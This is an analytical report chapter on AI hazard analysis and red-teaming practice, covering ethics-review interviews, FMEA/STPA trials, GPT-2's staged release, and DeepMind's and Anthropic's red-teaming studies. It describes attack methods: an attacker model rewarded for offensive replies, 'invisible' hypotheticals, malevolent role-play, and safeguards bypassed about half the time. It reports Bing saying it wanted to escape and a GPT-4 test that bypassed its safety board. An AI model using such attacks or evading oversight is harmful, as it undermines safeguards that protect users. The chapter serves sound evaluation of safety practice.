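The best public evidence of what practitioners did with these frameworks comes from interviews. Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues spoke to 30 people whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewees, from six unnamed companies, were 11 researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers.

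Four of the six companies had a formal ethics review team or programme. Reviewers usually began by listing possible harms, using published research, brainstorming and questions written in-house. Engineers then ran tests, which one engineer described as "bespoke for every project". Even the formal programmes let reviewers combine or adapt methods.

The participants defined risk differently. Some looked for harm to people, others for breaches of the company's principles, and a smaller number for violations of human rights. A product manager said that sociologists tend to think about harms while engineers think about failures. This flexibility helps with unfamiliar technology but makes reviews hard to compare.

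Product teams could choose whether to take part in some of the review, and adoption of those parts was patchy. Rismani and colleagues do not say how many of the four programmes had optional review.

Reviewers who found a problem could not necessarily get it fixed. An AI ethics analyst said that the people assessing part of a system may not "have decision-making power" to act on what they find. The analyst also said the work brought in no revenue and sometimes delayed a launch. A research scientist expected product teams to reply that a proposed fix did not fit how the company measured their performance. Some fixes would have taken months or years, and which ones went ahead depended largely on the product team's priorities and resources.

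The ethicists and social scientists had some independence, because they often worked outside the product teams and had no stake in a launch, but they had to persuade people who did have a stake. Their position resembled that of NASA's safety staff before the Columbia accident, though the consequences of failure were usually far less serious.

One program manager described teams trying to manage risks without guidance and asking "What's fair enough?" and "If I'm wrong, am I liable?" Two years earlier, Raji and colleagues had left open the question of what is fair enough.

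### Spreadsheets and liability

In a smaller study, *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) asked more directly about hazard analysis. They approached 37 people and interviewed eight: four in industry, three consultants and a university instructor. Only one described a formal process that the company tracked, and staff there still struggled to keep up with each new version of the product.

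Teams kept their records in spreadsheets and updated them by hand. One participant's company knew about specialised software but would not pay for it. Another participant had tried to introduce a new hazard analysis method at a company, which liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the team's schedule.

Regulation was the main reason for doing formal analysis, so companies outside regulated industries had little incentive to do it. Some had reason to avoid it, because a record of a hazard can later prove that the company knew about it. Two participants asked to see the interview questions in advance so they could get approval to answer. The companies behind SMIRK had similar worries.

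A consultant complained that some organisations analysed hazards mainly to placate newer employees. Meyer and Rowan's theory of ceremonial procedures would predict this, although a single complaint cannot show how common the practice was. Another participant's former employer had a more promising arrangement, paying a bonus to staff who reported a potential failure that later occurred.

Eight interviews are too few to establish how many companies used a method. The researchers found participants through personal contacts, and people who agreed to talk about hazards were probably more interested in them than most of their colleagues. The larger study has the same bias, since Rismani and colleagues recruited only specialists in ethical risk, and companies without such specialists may well have done less.

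### Five minutes on FMEA

Rismani and colleagues also asked their participants about FMEA and STPA, but the answers are not evidence that companies used either method. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with the participant for about ten minutes.

Participants liked the structure of both FMEA and STPA. Several thought FMEA resembled exercises they already did, and others valued that STPA starts from the people who could lose something. They were less sure about the details. A research scientist doubted that anyone could divide a large model into separate functions, which FMEA requires. Another said that nobody could tell whether some future harms were 10% or 90% likely. Participants ran out of time to comment properly on the last step of STPA.

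A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might have to hire a new type of employee. That remark is better evidence about practice in 2022 than the praise, because people are often polite about an idea an interviewer has just explained. None of the participants was an expert in safety engineering, and the researchers present the answers only as first impressions.

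### Trials since 2022

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) later applied both methods to text-to-image systems. The researchers studied how training data is prepared, how the model is combined with its safety filters, and how artists use the product. They gathered information from 15 artists and eight people who had developed, evaluated or released such systems.

FMEA identified 22 failure modes for the training data, 12 of them with clear social or ethical consequences. For example, a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words or words used mainly by particular social groups. The product would then serve artists from those groups badly. STPA found the same problem and some that FMEA had missed, such as an ethics team sending its requirements to the product team too late.

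Each of the six analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, not counting the interviews and workshops. A hospital FMEA takes far longer, but it brings together a whole team, while here a single researcher worked from interviews. The researchers call the work a proof of concept, not a full analysis. They also corrected the detection scale, which their earlier paper had described backwards.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) used STPA on an image generator and two medical systems under development, one to warn of sepsis in premature babies and one to set insulin doses. They found that the steps worked with few changes. Drawing who controls whom led them to ask whether doctors may ignore the sepsis alarm or must act on it. If they must act, the software partly controls the doctors. The researchers used this experience to write a guide for people with no training in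 system safety, and four people tested a draft.

These trials show that the methods can reveal problems in AI systems, but researchers ran the trials and no company had to act on the results. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) judged that developers of machine learning products rarely adopt FMEA or STPA because of the time, the cost and the shortage of expertise. They also found that, outside traditional safety-critical fields such as self-driving cars, most studies only discussed how people might use the methods. Their paper is a position paper based on earlier research, not a survey. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) urged AI developers to name their hazard analysis method in their safety frameworks. A company without a method could start by assigning one or two people to a trial of STPA.

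Hong and colleagues propose using language models to do much of the work of hazard analysis, and tried this on an app that recommends hiking trails. For less than $2, a model helped them list 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50, still far more than the *STPA Handbook* recommends. People still had to decide which hazards mattered, and the researchers designed controls for only three. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents another tool of this kind and also treats cost as the main obstacle. When the developers applied STPA to the tool itself, they found that it might email a report before anyone had resolved the errors in it.

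Google is an important exception. In December 2024, its reliability engineers reported in an article for USENIX, a computing association, that they had adopted STPA. Each analysis took weeks of an engineer's time. Together, the engineers' analyses revealed hundreds of ways that services could fail, and they made repairs before those failures caused an outage. So the pace of commercial software does not rule out STPA. But these analyses concern reliability, and an outage costs Google money almost at once. A biased image generator mostly harms other people, which may explain why companies have been slower to pay for the same analysis of such systems.

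### Scores

The first column of results covers what Raji and colleagues published, and the second covers practices at the six companies in the 2022 interviews. Most of the practitioners interviewed called their work ethics review, which is not a safety engineering term, so their scores serve as a comparison and do not suggest that anyone misused a term.

| Test | Published framework | Observed company practice |
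|---|---|---|
| Documented procedure | Partly passed. The stages and documents are clear, but users must decide how to score harms and what is acceptable. | Partly passed at the four companies with formal review, where staff adapted the method to each project. No public evidence for the other two. |
| Traceable records | Partly passed. The design history file would link findings to decisions, but the worked example omits it. | No public evidence. The companies' review files are private. |
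| Independent review | Partly passed. A dedicated team does the audit, but it works for the same company. | Partly passed. Many reviewers worked outside the product teams, but some reviews were optional. |
| Decision authority | Partly passed. Company leaders see the findings before launch, but no rule makes them respond. | Failed. Some reviewers could not act on their findings, and product teams' priorities largely decided what happened. |
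| Conformance | Failed. The company's own principles are the standard. | Failed. Practitioners used their own definitions and methods. |

Both the framework and the practice at the four companies with formal review are *partial methods*. Neither meets the check on substance, because the framework's only decisions are hypothetical and the interviews contain no identified example of a product that a review changed. The verdict on the companies is provisional, since their files might contain such a case.

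The largest difference is in who had the authority to decide. Raji and colleagues wrote for organisations that had already decided to audit, and could end the audit with a decision by company leaders without delaying anyone's product. In practice, some product teams could decline the review, and those that accepted it still had a launch deadline to meet. The interviews do not show that any of the six companies had tried the framework, so the lower score is not evidence that the framework failed in use.

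## Red teaming and release decisions for language models

The ethics reviewers in the 2022 interviews usually began by listing possible harms. Developers of language models also tested for harms more directly by having people, and later other models, attack a trained model to see what it would do. They called this red teaming, after a practice in computer security. This testing matters most if it can affect whether and how developers release a model, a decision OpenAI had faced with GPT-2 in 2019.

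### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that writes coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. It released only the smallest version at first because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or flood social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company released the rest over nine months. The table gives each version's size in parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and a score for how credible people found its text.

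| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Between releases, OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. The company also gave four research organisations access to the larger versions. Cornell University studied whether people believed the text, the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists might use it, the University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas tried to detect machine-written text.

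The results were mixed. The last step up in size added only 0.19 to the credibility score, which made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest version. The forums contained some talk of misuse but no sign that anyone was carrying it out, although skilled groups and governments would have been hard to observe. But the Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest version's text, whereas OpenAI had written three months earlier that a working detector would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more.

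OpenAI released the largest version anyway. In August it had said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan. Few of the practices in the earlier sections had a link like this between findings and release, stated in advance. But OpenAI never said which findings would be enough, so nobody outside the company could tell whether a credibility score of 8 would have stopped the release. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they found it difficult to weigh harms and benefits before publication, and saw an urgent need for "principled decision-making frameworks".

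Other pressures made the findings matter less. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding it protected the public less each month. By November, others had released larger models, and OpenAI kept to its original schedule partly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

In defence practice, the closest equivalent to staged release is the separate risk rating that engineers make before each trial of a vehicle. The comparison fails after the last stage, because the Army can park its vehicles if the risk turns out to be higher than expected, but OpenAI could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. A stage can also end before the developer intends. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, and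 that the model leaked 12 days later.

The partners were independent, but they needed OpenAI's permission to see the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests having a neutral third party choose who gets early access and a board oversee staged releases. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing their access if they published unflattering findings.

### A language model as the attacker

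In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the attacks on a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A second language model wrote questions, the chatbot answered, and a classifier (a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text) flagged the bad replies.

The attacking model wrote half a million questions when given a simple instruction to list them. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%). The researchers then trained the attacking model by rewarding it for every offensive reply, and the rate rose above 40%. By that point, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because the chatbot answered badly when asked what it would do if it were invisible.

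The same chatbot failed 3.7% or 40% of the time, depending on who was asking, so neither figure could serve as the probability in a risk matrix. Such figures are more useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot against the same attacker.

Perez and colleagues looked for other harms. In 1,709 of the half-million replies, the chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data. When the attacker asked for phone numbers 100,000 times, 3,206 replies contained one, and some of these numbers belonged to real people's mobile phones. Requests for home addresses produced only one, which appeared to be made up.

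If 100,000 independent attempts in the test for addresses produce no real address, a statistician can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 100,000. This limit holds only if the search program recognises every address, and only for questions like the ones in the test, whereas a persistent attacker would ask different ones.

Perez and colleagues traced some of their findings to a cause. One offensive joke about dyslexic people appeared 546 times in the training data, and they suggest removing such material from future models' data. They also suggest blocking certain phrases and adding better examples to the chatbot's instructions. A hazard log would list these as proposed controls that nobody had yet verified.

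The automated attacker complemented human testers. Of the 100 phrases most associated with offensive replies, 37 did not occur in an earlier dataset of conversations written by paid human attackers. Perez and colleagues do not claim to find every failure. The attacking model has its own biases, and a classifier that misses a type of harm will make the chatbot look safer than it is.

### Nearly 39,000 attacks by people

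Anthropic used human attackers on a larger scale. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to say something harmful. Behind the assistant were 12 models in three sizes, and the workers did not know which one they were talking to. The models also differed in their safeguards:

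- *Plain*: a language model with one example conversation to imitate.
- *Prompted*: the same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation.
- *Rejection sampling*: the prompted model writes 16 answers, and a scoring model selects the least harmful.
- *Reinforcement learning*: the developers train the model to write answers that the scoring model rates highly.

Models trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, but the other three types did not. Rejection sampling gave the best protection overall, though often because the assistant gave evasive answers. The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones. This surprised the researchers, because their earlier tests with a fixed set of prompts had shown that the examples worked. The result is a strong argument for red teaming, since a safeguard that looked effective in a standard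 test did little against people trying to defeat it.

The measurements were less reliable. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately did not define "harmful" and left it to the workers, who rated the success of their own attacks from 0 to 4. Three other people then rated a sample of 1,000 attacks. Agreement between the ratings was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attackers' own ratings raised it to 0.55. Some attacks asked for bomb-making instructions, and the researchers could not be sure that the workers knew enough to judge the answers.

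The coverage was uneven as well. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some kept filling in the same template because they were paid per task. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on Python programs. Anthropic's own staff got harmful answers by asking the assistant to play a malevolent character, an attack missing from the published data.

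The findings did change the models. At each turn a worker chose the more harmful of two answers, and Anthropic used these choices to train the scoring model used in rejection sampling and reinforcement learning. Further attacks then tested the resulting models. A reader can trace the problem to the control and then to the test, as in a good hazard log, though nobody formally accepted the remaining risk. The only release decision the paper discusses is about the data.

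### Experts and early users

OpenAI chose red teamers for its image generator DALL-E 2 by their field of expertise. According to Ganguli and colleagues, the categories of harm included bias, harassment, disinformation and copyright infringement. OpenAI published a document on the model's risks and limitations in April 2022, when it opened a preview to a few trusted users. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 179* lists some of the risks from that document, including gender and racial bias.

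This was an improvement on GPT-3, which companies were using commercially while scholars were still testing it for bias. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, says the company's strategy had been to do both in parallel and "maybe that should change for future models."

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reports that by 18 May users had created more than three million images. The company had improved its text filters and planned to admit up to 1,000 new users a week. It later changed how the system handled requests such as "firefighter" that do not specify race or gender. OpenAI says that after the change users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

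OpenAI identified a hazard, applied a control and measured the effect, whereas the published Codex analysis did not include all three steps. But "12 times" could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%, which would leave very different amounts of bias. OpenAI also ran the evaluation itself.

A larger team of experts tested GPT-4. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023) reports that OpenAI hired 50 academics and other specialists, who spent six months trying to break the model. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got it to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) reports that specialists in biological and nuclear risks also had early access. Both accounts appeared in 2023, but most of the testing took place in 2022, within the period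 this report covers.

Experts can judge answers that Anthropic's crowdworkers could not, but an expert panel tests only the fields that the developer thought to recruit from.

### Is it red teaming?

In a red-teaming exercise, a bank might hire people to break into its network while its own security staff try to catch them. The bank learns how the attackers got in, how long they went unnoticed, and whether anyone stopped them. Khlaaf objects that AI researchers kept the name but dropped much of this purpose. They probe a model for harmful outputs and update it later, without measuring how well it can actively resist an attack. Khlaaf thinks they probably wanted boundary testing or stress testing, in which engineers try extreme or unusual inputs to discover unknown failures.

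The objection applies to the 2022 studies, because neither Perez and colleagues nor Ganguli and colleagues tested whether a company would notice a malicious user and respond. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* also argues that developers who attack a finished system are too late to question the plan for it.

In 2025 Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, made the more serious charge in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI labs use red teaming in safety cases as a substitute for HAZOP, FMEA and fault tree analysis. These methods make analysts search systematically for causes. Fault tree analysis, for example, works backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to advise nurses on drug doses. A red team might find questions that produce a wrong dose. A HAZOP team would also ask what happens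 if the advice arrives late, reaches the wrong ward, or does not arrive at all. These failures can all happen without a bad answer from the model.

Khlaaf and West also object that testers who don't know where a model will be used cannot show that it is safe there, and that the safeguards developers add after red teaming have proved brittle. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* supports the second point, finding that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent, this would happen even with a safeguard that had a 93% chance of blocking each one.

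The charge that red teaming displaces hazard analysis applies mainly to later practice. Khlaaf and West were writing about military systems and the labs' recent safety frameworks. The 2022 studies did not offer red teaming as a replacement, and Perez and colleagues call their approach "one promising tool (among many needed)". Developers could also use both methods.

A practice with the wrong label can still be a method. Stress testing is respectable engineering, and Anthropic's results would be the same if the company had called its study a stress test. The label matters more to outsiders, because a customer who knows about security exercises could reasonably assume that a developer with a "red team" has practised detecting attacks.

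### Coverage, stopping and release

Even when judged as stress testing, the practices need rules for what to test, when to stop and what to do with the results. SMIRK's testers had a coverage rule that required them to include every pair of driving conditions at least once, so they knew both what to test and when to stop.

| Practice | What it covered | When testing ended | Link to release |
|---|---|---|---|
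| GPT-2 | Misuse, bias, credibility and detection | After nine months, broadly on schedule | Findings could change the plan, but OpenAI set no threshold |
| DeepMind's automated attacks | Questions a language model would write, including some on chosen topics | At a preset number of questions | None stated |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | Whatever the workers thought of | No stated rule | None, but the results went into training |
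| DALL-E 2 | The experts' fields, then early users' requests | No public rule | OpenAI admitted more users as it improved the filters |
| GPT-4 | The experts' fields | After about six months | A joint safety board was supposed to review the model |

None of these has a coverage rule like SMIRK's. Such a rule may be impossible, because people can type anything into a language model. Ganguli and colleagues describe the space of possible harms as "unknown and unbounded". Their reviewers sorted attacks into 20 categories and put many under "Other", so testers who had worked only from the list would have missed them. The researchers suggest combining a list of known harms with free exploration.

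Stopping rules are easier. A developer could decide in advance to continue red teaming until 1,000 consecutive attacks reveal no new type of failure. The number would be arbitrary, but the rule would prevent a team from stopping early because the launch date had arrived.

### Who could delay a release?

OpenAI decided alone when to release GPT-2 and DALL-E 2. The decision to release GPT-4 also involved Microsoft, which wanted the model for its search engine, Bing. The two companies had set up a joint deployment safety board to review new models for major risks before the public could use them.

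In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval, according to a copy of the story on The Lowdown Blog (2024). He had heard this from others at the company. He added that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch.

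Microsoft disputed the account: its spokesperson Frank Shaw says in the NZ Herald's version of the story that the tests did not use GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft has since confirmed that they did use GPT-4, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. That article summarises an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. The magazine also found that the test bypassed the board and that OpenAI had advised against it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises part of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, likewise says that the committee had not approved the test.

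The evidence is therefore good, but stronger on some points than others. Microsoft has confirmed the use of GPT-4. The evidence for the lack of approval comes largely from insiders' accounts and internal documents, and the three investigations may have relied on some of the same people.

US defence rules require the responsible body to accept a risk before people are exposed to the hazard, but here the public was exposed first. The warnings were also specific. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found a complaint on Microsoft's support forum, dated 23 November 2022, that the chatbot was misbehaving. The site considered it very similar to the complaints that followed the wider launch in February 2023. By then the chatbot had told a newspaper columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape (Fortune, 2023).

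Microsoft had its own review. Semafor reports that its president, Brad Smith, said researchers, policy experts and engineers had thoroughly assessed the technology before its release. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that a Microsoft vice president, Yusuf Mehdi, defended public testing by saying that nobody can "build the perfect product in a lab". Some failures do appear only in long conversations with real users, and the DALL-E 2 preview relied on the same idea. But people joined a waiting list for that preview, while users in India did not know that they were testing GPT-4.

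The joint committee may have had some power. Hagey reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's directors in the winter of 2022 that the committee had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. So the committee did not approve everything, but the directors above it had received the wrong information. NASA's managers had a similar problem before the Columbia accident.

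### What developers said later

By 2025 Google DeepMind had a more precise role for red teaming. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes writing an argument that the safeguards are sufficient, identifying its key assumptions and having a red team attack them. The team should be separate from the people who built the safeguards, and it should get advantages such as full knowledge of the defences, because a determined criminal may try harder than any employee. This answers part of Khlaaf and West's criticism, since the red team now tests a safety argument instead of replacing one.

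Shah and colleagues write that red teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, "but more research is needed to relate that to overall risk." Perez and colleagues' two very different failure rates illustrate the same difficulty. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), relating red-team results to overall risk would require developers to work out who the real attackers are, what resources they have and how motivated they are, and then to argue that the red team is about as capable.

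Common standards were also still missing. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for an agreed set, along with a clear way to halt AI agents when testers find a serious flaw. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) advises developers of high-risk systems to write down the attackers' abilities, the tools they may use and what counts as success. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) proposes tying release directly to test results for systems in which several AI agents work together. Testers would approve a set of operating rules only if its failure rates stayed below a stated limit, and would repeat the tests after any change to the model. Ganguli and colleagues asked in 2022 what constitutes a successful attack, and *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) takes up the question again.

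### Scores

| Practice | Documented procedure | Traceable records | Independent review | Decision authority | Conformance | Did a finding change a decision? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 staged release | Partly passed | Partly passed | Partly passed | Partly passed | Failed | Unclear | Partial method |
| DeepMind's automated attacks | Passed | Partly passed | No public evidence | Does not apply | Failed | No public evidence | Partial method |
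| Anthropic's crowdworker study | Partly passed | Partly passed | Partly passed | Does not apply | Failed | Yes | Partial method |
| DALL-E 2 preview | Partly passed | Partly passed | Partly passed | No public evidence | Failed | Yes | Partial method |
| GPT-4 testing | Partly passed | Partly passed | Partly passed | Failed | Failed | No public evidence | Partial method |

DeepMind's study passes the procedure test because another team could run the same steps on its own chatbot, using a fixed number of questions and a fixed scoring method. Anthropic's study comes closest to a full method and lacks only a complete procedure, which would need a definition of harm and a rule for when to stop.

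GPT-2 is marked "unclear" because there is disagreement about what counts as a finding. OpenAI's fears in February 2019 delayed the larger versions, but it had them before its partners began their research, and none of the partners' results is known to have changed the schedule. GPT-4 fails on decision authority because of the India test. A more lenient reader could raise that to a partial pass if the joint board kept the unapproved enhancements out of the product, but the verdict would be the same.
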